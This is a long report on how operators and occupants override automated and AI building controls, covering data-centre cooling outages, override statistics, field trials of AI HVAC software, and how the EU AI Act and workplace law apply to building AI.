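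Microsoft's explanation changed as its investigation went on. In its preliminary review, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, Microsoft said the night team was too small to restart the chillers in time and the emergency procedure was too slow for an event of that size. It temporarily increased the team from three to seven. It also found that the chillers had not sent their pumps the signal to run. In its later review, Microsoft concluded that the existing staff could have prevented the outage by restarting chillers in order of heat load. Michael Hughes, a Microsoft vice president, said the three were only the staff available to reset chillers and that others were also on site.

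The later conclusion is plausible, because staff went to eight other chillers before the five that mattered most. But it is Microsoft's judgement of its own staffing, and nobody has rerun the event with the new order. Hughes argued that the automatic restart should have made manual work unnecessary, and Microsoft has since changed the software. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, suggested that a well-designed drill might have helped the staff or shown that they needed more people.

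The most useful handover message here would have been a list of chillers ranked by the time left before each became too hot to restart. The staff could intervene from the start, so lack of authority was not the problem.

In the other case, people caused the failure. Trading on CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, stopped for more than ten hours on 28 November 2025 after cooling failed at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). According to CME, the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

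According to a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed, workers had switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode the day before the failure, against protocol (Carrier Management, 2025). The roughly 20-year-old site did not automate critical functions, and industry executives blamed the failure on a lack of basic automatic temperature control and of systems that can override human mistakes. This suggests a role for interlocks that limit people's commands as well as the AI's.

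Mistakes of this kind are common. According to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), failure to follow established procedures remains the leading cause of data-centre outages that involve human error. The institute also warns that more automation can cause different kinds of problems. The Sydney outage, in which an automatic restart failed, is an example.

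CyrusOne has since revised its cold-weather procedures, added engineers on site and increased training. None of these changes would have helped CME decide that day whether to switch to its backup data centre in the New York area. The exchange did not switch, because the information it had suggested a short outage. An estimate of the time left should therefore include its uncertainty and the latest time at which a slower alternative can still begin.

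## What operators and occupants do with overrides

In Aurora, workers helped cause a cooling failure by departing from procedure. In Sydney, staff had to take over because an automatic restart had failed. Most overrides are routine, such as when an operator speeds up a fan because a meeting room is stuffy, or an office worker presses a button to open a window. Some engineers see these mainly as wasted energy, others as corrections for faults that the controller cannot detect. Nearly all the evidence comes from conventional automation, and much of it measures something other than overrides.

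### Frequency, duration and effect

The frequency of overrides is a simple count, and their duration can be calculated from start and end times. Establishing whether an override improved the outcome is much harder because it requires estimating what the automatic command would have done instead.

The three measures can give very different pictures of the same building. Suppose that operators issue 100 overrides in a 30-day month. Ninety-nine last two hours each, and one lasts all month because someone forgot it. By count, forgotten overrides are 1% of the total. By duration, the forgotten one accounts for 720 of 918 hours, or 78%. In general,

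average number in force = new overrides per hour × average duration in hours,

which here comes to about 1.3. An auditor who visits on any day will find the forgotten override and perhaps one other. The operators will remember dozens of sensible ones that they released the same afternoon. Both are describing the building accurately, and neither knows whether the rooms were better off.

### What surveys of buildings count

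The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs a programme called Re-tuning, in which staff search a building's records for wasteful control settings and correct them at little or no cost. *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities in U.S. commercial buildings* (Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues, 2021) analysed building automation data from 151 buildings in the programme. Almost every building had something to correct. The 20 most common problems each appeared in 23% to 74% of the buildings, and 40% of these problems involved air handlers. The problems had little to do with a building's age or size and depended more on how people ran it.

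Staff made at least some of the corrections in 69 of the buildings. The median saving was 12% of the whole building's energy use, and savings ranged from zero to 50%. The median does not predict what the other 82 buildings would save, because their staff may have had less time, money or interest.

Overrides are a small part of this study. *Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning* (Katipamula and Fernandez, 2020), a presentation on the same buildings, lists 147 possible corrections, 39 of them for air handlers. One of those 39 is removing manual overrides and restoring automatic control. The presentation's summary of common problems includes missing schedules, missing night setbacks and faulty sensors, but not overrides. This does not prove that overrides were rare, because a fan that someone forced on and forgot can look much like a fan without a schedule.

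The study therefore measured how many buildings had each kind of problem and the energy saved by fixing a mixture of them. It did not time individual overrides or test the effect of releasing them, so the 12% should not be cited as the energy wasted by overrides.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a better method for measuring how common and persistent a problem is, although it has applied the method to faults rather than overrides. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected reports from six suppliers of fault-detection software and one large building owner. The results cover 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 terminal units, the boxes that regulate airflow to individual rooms or zones. For each fault, the team calculated the share of equipment that ever had it, then the share of monitored days on which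 it was present in the affected equipment.

The most common air-handler fault was a supply-air temperature that did not match its setpoint, which 55% of the units had at some point. The most persistent fault involved supply-air humidity and was present on 43% of days in the units it affected. Terminal units with faulty carbon dioxide sensors had the fault on more than half of the monitored days, which is a problem for any controller that sets ventilation by those sensors.

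On an average day, 40% of air handlers and 30% of terminal units had at least one reported fault. The method counts even an hour-long fault as a full day. The software can raise false alarms, though preliminary site visits suggested its reports were generally accurate.

The same two calculations would work for overrides, using records from the priority arrays. For now, fault counts and override counts can't be fully separated, because a supply-air temperature can miss its setpoint either when a valve has failed or when an operator has overridden the valve to the wrong position. Crowe and colleagues had no data on why some faults persisted, but they suggest that operators may tolerate the ones that seem harmless or cost too much to diagnose.

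The volume of fault reports may also explain the overrides. The average building had 245 reported faults a month in its air handlers and terminal units alone. An operator who cannot repair that many faults may well override a few of the affected units to keep the rooms usable.

### Why operators depart from the intended settings

For *Behavioral strategies to bridge the gap between potential and actual savings in commercial buildings*, Moezzi, Hammer and colleagues (2014) asked California's building operators about their work. They held a workshop, interviewed operators and energy managers, and carried out four case studies with site visits. They also analysed 9,261 survey responses from the occupants of 101 buildings.

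Most operators said they did not regularly see energy bills. Their employers emphasized customer service, staffing was often minimal, and the building automation systems were hard to use without better training. Several departments influenced a building's energy use, but none had energy as a core responsibility. Occupants were surprisingly dissatisfied with temperature and air quality, so operators had many real complaints to handle.

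These conditions give operators a reason to apply an override and little reason to release it. An operator who speeds up a fan after a complaint has a happier tenant within the hour, while somebody else sees the cost on a bill weeks later. If the operator later releases the override, they get the blame if the complaint comes back, and nobody notices the saving if it doesn't. This is an inference from the interviews, but it explains why overrides can last so long, without the assumption that operators are careless.

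The interviews cannot be used to estimate an override rate because Moezzi and colleagues did not seek a statistically representative sample. Many of their contacts worked in better-performing buildings, mostly offices, and operators elsewhere may have less time and even less information.

Katipamula and Fernandez reached similar conclusions from working with building staff. Operators need to know that they can make minor changes without risking punishment, and they gain confidence by making small changes and watching how the building and its occupants respond. Postponing the changes until after the review did not work. Even so, staff at the 69 buildings made only about 60% of the corrections involving schedules, 50% of those in individual zones and 35% of those involving chilled water.

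### When operators switch the AI off

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US federal buildings, tested machine-learning software from Nantum AI at a Las Vegas courthouse and eventually disabled it. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) describes the trial. A GEB, or grid-interactive efficient building, adjusts its electricity use to suit the power grid. The software predicted when the building's demand would peak. Fixed rules then cut demand in stages, first by cooling the building in advance, then raising the supply air temperature, and then lowering the duct pressure so that the fans slowed down.

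Early in the trial, the duct pressure went too low, so less air reached the rooms. People complained that the rooms felt muggy, and the software had to be overridden. The project team fixed that problem by the end of the study, but temperatures also drifted too far from comfortable levels, and complaints about hot and cold rooms increased. The operations team eventually asked GSA to disable the software.

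By then it had cut the building's energy use by 4.3% compared with 2021. The staff liked some of its features, including how it timed the morning warm-up. They also learned from its charts that some pumps were running too much. The team was engaged and the building was already efficient, so it is hard to attribute the decision to a general dislike of automation.

GSA does not say how many overrides there were, how long they lasted or how conditions compared with and without them. It reports that the software's peak-demand control engaged on 75% of peak days. This does not mean that operators accepted 75% of the software's actions, because GSA suggests that other efficiency measures and the building's response to changed setpoints may explain the days when the control did not engage.

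Staff had responded better to an earlier federal trial of the same technology. *Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform* (Pachuta, Dean and colleagues, 2022) reports on four federal buildings, where focus groups rated the software's ease of operation at 3.99 out of 5. The team had considered how supportive each building's staff were when it chose the sites, which probably helped the ratings. The modelled saving was 11% for one whole building and 5.1% for another. The trial's stated objectives covered energy, cost, installation time and staff opinion, but not overrides.

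In their experience paper, Zech and colleagues make the stronger claim that operators will disable a system they do not trust, so explanations are a condition for adoption. They do not report how many operators disabled a system.

The Las Vegas case fits the claim only loosely, because the operators had the software disabled after it had made people uncomfortable. Better explanations of its decisions would not have made the courtrooms less muggy. Distrust may still have made the team less patient, and in other buildings it may lead operators to reject a controller that works well. Separating the effects of distrust and poor control would require comparing buildings with equally good control but different levels of trust. Researchers could, for example, give explanations to only half of the operators and record how long each group leaves the AI running.

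Published override rates for AI controllers are hard to find, and Google's 2018 account of its data centres does not include one. A Wisconsin trial described in Focus on Energy's *AI-Enabled HVAC Controls Field Study* is testing two commercial AI platforms between June and December 2026 to measure energy savings, operational benefits and cost-effectiveness. The trial does not aim to measure overrides, but logging them would take little extra work and could help fill the gap.

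Their absence can also bias the energy results. People are most likely to override an AI when it performs badly, so analysts who leave out the overridden hours also leave out some of its worst performance. If they keep those hours in, they credit the AI with decisions that a person made. A trial should report the saving with and without the overridden hours, along with the number of hours in which the AI was available, in control, overridden and switched off. If the AI only advises, the trial should report the share of recommendations that operators accepted and some check on whether they were right to accept them.

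### Occupants at the window

People who work in a building often have their own controls. *The gap between automated building management system and office occupants' manual window operations* (Korsavi, Jones and Fuertes, 2021) covers ten single-person offices at the University of Plymouth in the UK from November 2015 to December 2020. Each office had one motorised window, which the building automation system opened according to indoor temperature. The occupant could override the system with a push button.

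The automation used nine programs over the five years. Eight of them responded to indoor temperature, opening the window by a further 20% of its full range for each 1 °C rise. When occupants took over, they opened it by only 6–8% per degree.

One program began opening the window at 19 °C and had it fully open at 24 °C. The occupants' choices differed from this program by less than 10 percentage points at 20 °C and by more than 40 at 25 °C. Another program, which had the window fully open at 22 °C, differed from the occupants' choices by 45 to 55 points.

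The ninth program kept the window closed. It was the most used, covering 409 of the 607 monthly office records analysed, or about two-thirds. In those months, anyone who wanted fresh air had to override the automation, so a high count of overrides would reflect the program's default rather than distrust. Korsavi and colleagues suggest treating this program as a form of manual control.

With that program, occupants opened their windows by about 20% when the room was at 20 °C and 70% when it was at 28 °C. But temperature explained only 13% of the variation in their choices. Stale air, noise, rain and habit might explain some of the rest. A controller that learned only from temperature would poorly predict when a particular person wanted the window open.

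The study measured how far people departed from the automatic setting, but not how much energy they saved or wasted. It inferred overrides from hourly window positions, counting any position that matched none of the nine programs as the occupant's choice. It therefore missed occupants who happened to choose the same position as the program and those who opened the window for ten minutes between readings.

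Overrides are also difficult to use in designing a better program because occupants make them only when they are unhappy enough to act, and leave the automatic setting alone when it suits them. A program fitted only to overrides could therefore change settings that most people were content with. The records from the closed-window program are less affected, because the occupant made nearly every decision to open the window.

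### Thermostats during peak demand

Overrides matter most to a power company during a demand-response event, when it asks customers to cut their electricity use for a few hours because demand is high. A common method is to let rooms get warmer on summer afternoons. If occupants turn their thermostats back down, the company loses part of the reduction it expected.

The timing of overrides matters as well as their number. Suppose that 1,000 thermostats each cut demand by 1 kW for two hours, and 200 people override theirs after the first hour. The energy saved falls by 10%, from 2,000 to 1,800 kilowatt-hours. But the reduction in the second hour, which may be when the grid needs it most, falls by 20%, from 1,000 to 800 kW. If the same 200 people had acted in the first minute, the override rate would have been the same, but both figures would have fallen by 20%.

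Occupants of commercial buildings may have no thermostat they can change. In *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues describe a field test in which software gradually raised the average cooling setpoint from about 21.5 °C to just under 24 °C over 45 minutes. Demand fell by about 500 kW for much of the event, and no room went above the comfort limit of 25.6 °C. People can be unhappy even in a room that stays within its limit, but the results do not include occupants' reactions.

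In Las Vegas, GSA ran three simulated demand-response events, which cut demand by an average of 8%. Dissatisfied occupants called the operations team during the trial, so a count of thermostat overrides would have missed their complaints. Researchers comparing override rates between homes and offices need to count such calls too.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, de Nijs and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controller that learns from occupants' overrides. At each step, the controller records 1 if someone turned the air conditioning on, −1 if someone turned it off and 0 if nobody intervened. It uses the recent values, along with temperatures, occupancy and electricity prices, to make its next decision, so that it stops repeating decisions that people keep reversing. In simulation, the controller cut costs compared with simpler rules and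 kept comfort the same or improved it.

Unlike simulated occupants, real people may not press the button when they are uncomfortable. Someone who doesn't press it could be comfortable, not know how to use the control, or have given up on it. Liang and colleagues cite earlier findings that 15–28% of occupants were dissatisfied even though they could change the temperature setting. A learning controller that counts the lack of a press as approval could therefore perform worse over time for the people who complain least.

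### Expiry times, names, reasons and reviews

The most striking result for any remedy comes from an office building in Auckland, New Zealand, where tenants could press an anonymous button to keep the heating, cooling and ventilation running for up to 12 hours. A new owner replaced the button with a booking system that required a name, set a default time limit and produced monthly reports for each tenant and floor. *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot*, an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*, reports that after-hours electricity use for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 48% per square metre of floor after the change.

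Elwin McKay-Smith, who wrote the article, is managing director of a controls company and specialises in after-hours control, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The published figures don't establish his conclusion that people behave differently once their names are attached to their requests.

They cover 34 months, but the article does not specify which months came before the change. Because 34 months is not a whole number of years, the periods before and after cannot both be whole years, and the weather may have skewed the comparison. There was no comparison building. During the same programme, the owner also corrected the metering, replaced the equipment that supplies fresh air and improved the building automation system's displays. The new equipment could reduce after-hours electricity use by itself, and the corrected meters could change the readings even if electricity use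 stayed the same.

The booking system also combined three remedies. If the average button press had kept the system running for six hours and the new default was three, electricity use could fall by about half with the same number of requests. The time limit would then account for the whole reduction, and the names would have had no effect. Records of how many requests tenants made, and how long each ran, could show whether this happened. The article also does not report whether people working late were still comfortable. Some may have decided that booking was too much trouble and sat in the heat.

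A large saving is still plausible, because the old button could run the system for many hours after everyone had left. But the 48% figure should not serve as a forecast for other buildings, and it applies only to after-hours use. The whole building's energy use fell by 11.8% between 2022 and 2023, including the effect of all the other upgrades.

The case for expiry times is strong even without a good trial. In the example of 100 overrides in a month, a 24-hour limit would end only the forgotten one early and would cut the total from 918 override-hours to 222. But the same limit would end an override holding a damper in place because its sensor had failed.

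Software can look for overrides that have gone on too long and ask a person about them. A 2009 report published by the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a US federal power agency, already included an algorithm for controllers left in manual. In *From fault-detection to automated fault correction*, Pritoni, Lin and colleagues (2022) later tested automatic release of overrides on an air handler, six terminal units, three fan coils and a heat-recovery ventilator in buildings in Vancouver and Atlanta.

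The release worked, but the test procedure allowed the researchers to create a fault or assume that one was present. The trial therefore shows that software can release an override, but it provides no evidence of how often operators forget one or how much the average release saves.

Granderson and colleagues describe a case in which someone overrode a chilled-water valve to a partly open position shortly after 2 p.m. on 1 August. The valve had been fully open and the supply air was still too warm, so the override made the problem worse. The software diagnosed the problem and, with an operator's authorisation, released the valve at about 9 a.m. the next day. The valve fully opened again and the air cooled. The override had lasted about 19 hours, so a 24-hour expiry time would have released the valve later than the review did.

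This is a rare case in which the record shows an override's effect as well as its duration, but it is only one case. The account does not explain why someone partly closed the valve, and the team did not measure the energy involved. The team advises flagging any override that lasts longer than a set time and leaving the final decision to the building's staff. The organisation must also decide in advance who may authorise a release.

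A power cut can serve as a crude version of the same experiment. *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* (McBeath, 2025), a blog post from a company that analyses its clients' energy use, describes four campus buildings where an outage cleared forgotten overrides. Their cooling load and power demand were lower after the restart. But milder weather or emptier rooms could have the same effect, and the outage reset everything else as well. The evidence is also anecdotal and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

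None of these trials tested whether recording a reason for each override helps. A recorded reason would help with the hardest part of a review, telling a forgotten override from one that is keeping a faulty system running. People would probably use a short menu (complaint, failed part, test or special event) more than a blank text box, and each choice could have its own default expiry. Choosing "failed part" could open a repair order and keep the override in place until a technician closes the order.

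Naming users in the log may have a drawback as well as a benefit. If operators expect managers to use the log against them, they may hesitate to override when they should, or go to the equipment and turn its switch to "hand", which the log may not record. Katipamula and Fernandez found that the same fear of punishment discouraged operators from making improvements.

Reviews also have to lead to action. The Re-tuning buildings had expert help and a list of problems, but many corrections still did not happen. A weekly list of the five longest overrides, with names and reasons, is more likely to get attention than another set of 245 fault reports.

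### The same override can help and then waste energy

People who see overrides as waste can point to the Auckland button and the forgotten settings that the power cut cleared. Those who see them as repairs can point to Las Vegas, where an override dealt with low airflow that the software had itself caused, and to the 40% of air handlers with a reported fault on an average day. The two sides are often looking at different stages of the same override. A simple account of its value is

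net benefit = b × hours while the reason lasts − c × hours afterwards,

where b is the benefit per hour while there is a reason for the override and c is the cost per hour once the reason has gone. Suppose that a faster fan is worth 10 units an hour during a two-hour meeting and wastes 1 unit an hour after that. The override remains worthwhile overall for 20 hours after the meeting ends. If it lasts the whole month, the net result is a loss of 698 units, although the operator was right to issue it.

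The valve in the August example would have a negative b from the start, so no expiry time could have made that override useful. In Las Vegas, the benefit would have lasted until someone raised the minimum duct pressure. The remedy therefore depends on the problem. If a building has too many bad overrides, better information for operators would help. If too many good ones last too long, expiry times would help. If the controller keeps making good ones necessary, only a change to the controller or the equipment would help.

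The pattern of overrides is useful evidence of where an AI performs badly. If most happen on hot afternoons in rooms on the west side, engineers know where to look. A falling count is harder to interpret, because the AI may have improved, or the operators may have switched it off or stopped paying attention.

The best way to find out whether an old override is still useful is to release it and watch whether the temperature or carbon dioxide leaves its limits. An operator can do this during working hours, with the original reason for the override at hand. In an isolation room or operating theatre, staff need to check the room and its equipment before anyone releases an override. If operators reinstate the same override within a day of every release, it is probably compensating for an unrepaired fault.

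## What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to let people override and stop them. Most office temperature controllers probably fall outside that class. Other laws still apply, because employers have to provide adequate air whatever software runs the fans.

The AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text. A learning controller fits that definition, but an ordinary sequence of operations does not, because a recital (explanatory note) excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote. A predictive controller with a hand-built physical model is harder to classify.

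### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 provides two routes. Under the first, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, and that product must need an outside assessment before sale. Products covered by these laws include lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment. Software sold separately from the product can still count as its safety component.

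The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. The entry closest to building control covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heat and electricity. Recital 55 gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph, 6(1a), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience. Paragraph 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its supplier calls it an energy optimiser.

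Guidance is still provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) predate the July amendment and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft adds a requirement to the infrastructure route that the organisation using the AI be a "critical entity", designated by its government as essential under a separate directive.

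### An office temperature optimiser

Software that chooses room and supply-air temperatures in an office to save energy is very unlikely to be high-risk. Annex III has no entry for offices, and its entry on heating supply almost certainly means infrastructure such as district heating networks. The software's purpose also matches the exclusion for optimisation, and an office at 27 °C is uncomfortable but rarely dangerous.

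The same software might be a safety component in a care home, where a heating failure in January could endanger residents. Even then, it would not be high-risk unless it also belonged to a listed product that needs an outside assessment. A learned controller that supervises the flame in a gas boiler could meet that test. Software that only sends the boiler a water-temperature setpoint probably would not, as long as the boiler's own safety devices work independently of it.

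Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed, so adding ordinary offices would require new legislation. When it considers an addition, it must take into account how autonomously the AI acts and whether a person can override it.

### A data-centre cooling controller

Cloud computing centres can be critical digital infrastructure, so a cooling controller there is more likely to be high-risk. If the draft guidelines are right, the first thing to check is whether the operator has been designated a critical entity, so the same software could be high-risk in one data centre and not in another. According to McCann FitzGerald, the operator does not have to tell its supplier about the designation and can instead demand compliance with the high-risk requirements in its purchasing documents.

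For a designated operator, whether the controller is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. The European Commission's draft examples include the fire alarm controller from recital 55 but no cooling system. They exclude software that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because separate systems handle the core safety functions. Google's 2018 cooling system similarly kept its AI separate from the local safety limits, so by analogy a controller of that kind would not be high-risk. A controller that also starts spare chillers or shuts down servers before they overheat is more likely to count as a safety component, because part of its purpose is to protect property.

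Cooling failures like those in Sydney and Aurora mainly threaten equipment and service. The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but paragraph 6(1b), which brings optimisers back in, mentions only health and safety. Under the amended wording, an optimiser whose failure could ruin servers but hurt nobody therefore seems to stay excluded, though this reading is untested.

A cloud outage could also harm people indirectly, for example by cutting a hospital off from its records. The draft examples suggest that this link is too remote, because they exclude software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, even though a bad forecast could disrupt supply. But the examples are not entirely consistent. McCann FitzGerald lists software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it monitors critical functions such as load distribution, but the Commission's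 examples describe a very similar system, whose findings an operator checks, as having no direct safety function.

### Software that commands smoke-control fans

Smoke-control software is meant to protect people in a fire, so it has a safety function and the exclusion for optimisation does not cover it. It is still uncertain whether either route to high-risk status applies.

In a cloud computing centre run by a critical entity, the software closely resembles the fire alarm controller in the Commission's examples and would very likely be high-risk. In an office tower or a hospital, the infrastructure entry doesn't apply. Many smoke fans and dampers come under the EU's law on construction products, but Annex I doesn't list that law. A system that lives depend on could therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

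Machinery law may close part of this gap. It covers many kinds of fan and requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. But the July amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including its article on human oversight, does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Whether a smoke-control system counts as machinery depends on how its maker designs and sells it.

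If an ordinary AI energy controller shares a fan with the smoke-control system, its failure should not endanger anyone as long as fire commands always take precedence. But a controller that could hold a damper shut during a fire could be a safety component, because its failure would endanger people, even though its maker intended it only to save energy. An owner who uses an ordinary optimiser for a high-risk purpose can also take on the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts a supplier that clearly ruled out such a use.

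### The claim that building AI is low-risk

The AI Act has no general category for building AI. Under Article 6, a system's classification depends on its purpose and the consequences of its failure, with no threshold for how often it fails. Zech and colleagues therefore describe the law too broadly when they write that it classifies building AI as low-risk because dangerous failures are rare. Their practical conclusion is still mostly right for the heating, ventilation and lighting systems they study, and the July amendment strengthens it.

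According to a later passage in the same paper, the Act requires transparency, logging and human oversight for certain building automation systems. The two statements are compatible only if the first is a rule of thumb with exceptions, and the smoke-control case shows that an exception can be large.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The left column below paraphrases the abilities the supervising person must have. The right column gives possible ways to provide them in a building and is not part of the law.

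| The supervisor must be able to | Possible arrangement in a building |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | A list of conditions missing from the training data, and a display of what the equipment is actually doing |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Training that includes plausible but wrong recommendations |
| Interpret its output correctly | A label on each setpoint that rests on an estimated reading |
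| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An operator command at a priority that the AI cannot overwrite |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A button that releases the AI's commands and starts a tested fallback |

The last requirement needs the most care in a building. Stopping the software that commands a smoke fan must not stop the fan during a fire, so the provider has to specify what takes over. Article 14 gives people precedence only over the AI's output, so it doesn't entitle an operator to defeat an interlock or override the firefighters' panel.

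Oversight measures must suit the risk, the AI's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every command, which would be impractical at five-minute intervals. It also does not require an AI to withhold action when its predictions are uncertain. Article 15 requires a suitable level of robustness and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it, so a fallback is one way to comply but is not mandatory.

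Article 26 places separate duties on the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A night operator who needs a manager's permission to press the override button would be a poor choice for this role. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months.

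### When the rules start

The July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

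Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one lawful early sale can exempt later units of the same design. According to McCann FitzGerald, older high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule is hard to apply to a controller that retrains every night, because its design may stay the same while its behaviour changes. The amendment does not specify when retraining becomes a significant design change.

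Some duties already apply to systems that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since July the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty could cover a chatbot that takes tenants' temperature complaints.

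### Who answers for a harmful setting

The AI Act leaves the EU's other product-safety rules in place and lets member states protect workers more strongly. Ordinary law therefore mostly determines who is responsible for harm, whether or not the AI is high-risk.

If an AI in an EU office cuts the fresh air to save fan power and staff become ill, the employer is the first to be held responsible. Directive 89/654/EEC, on workplaces, requires enough fresh air, working ventilation, and a warning of any breakdown where workers' health requires one. Under Directive 89/391/EEC, on safety at work, an employer who hires outside specialists remains responsible. Member states put these duties into national law, so penalties and the landlord's share of responsibility vary by country.

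The maker of the software may also be liable. The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. Damage to property used only for business is not covered, so an office owner with a frozen coil would have to rely on the supply contract or on other national law.

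In California, section 5142 of the state's workplace safety rules requires employers to run mechanical ventilation continuously during working hours and to supply at least as much outdoor air as the state building code required when the building received its permit. Exceptions include maintenance, emergency repairs and up to 90 hours a year when an electricity company asks customers, under a contract, to reduce demand. If an AI switched off the fans every afternoon to save money, the employer would be in breach unless enough outdoor air came in some other way.

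An injured visitor in California could sue the owner or operator for negligence and the manufacturer over a defective product. The claim against the manufacturer is easier if the controller is built into equipment, because US courts have not settled whether software alone is a product.

Published recommendations do not create duties by themselves. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recommends 68–76 °F (20–24 °C) for offices, but an AI that sets an office to 78 °F does not break a federal rule merely by exceeding that range. ASHRAE's Guideline 36 is also voluntary, and ASHRAE standards become binding only where a law, code or contract adopts them. A court may still treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

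Zech and colleagues say facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, but cite no law. In both examples, the employer owes the duty to workers, although national law or a manager's own negligence can also make the manager liable. A log that separates the AI's commands from the operator's can help establish who caused a harmful setting. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose such evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
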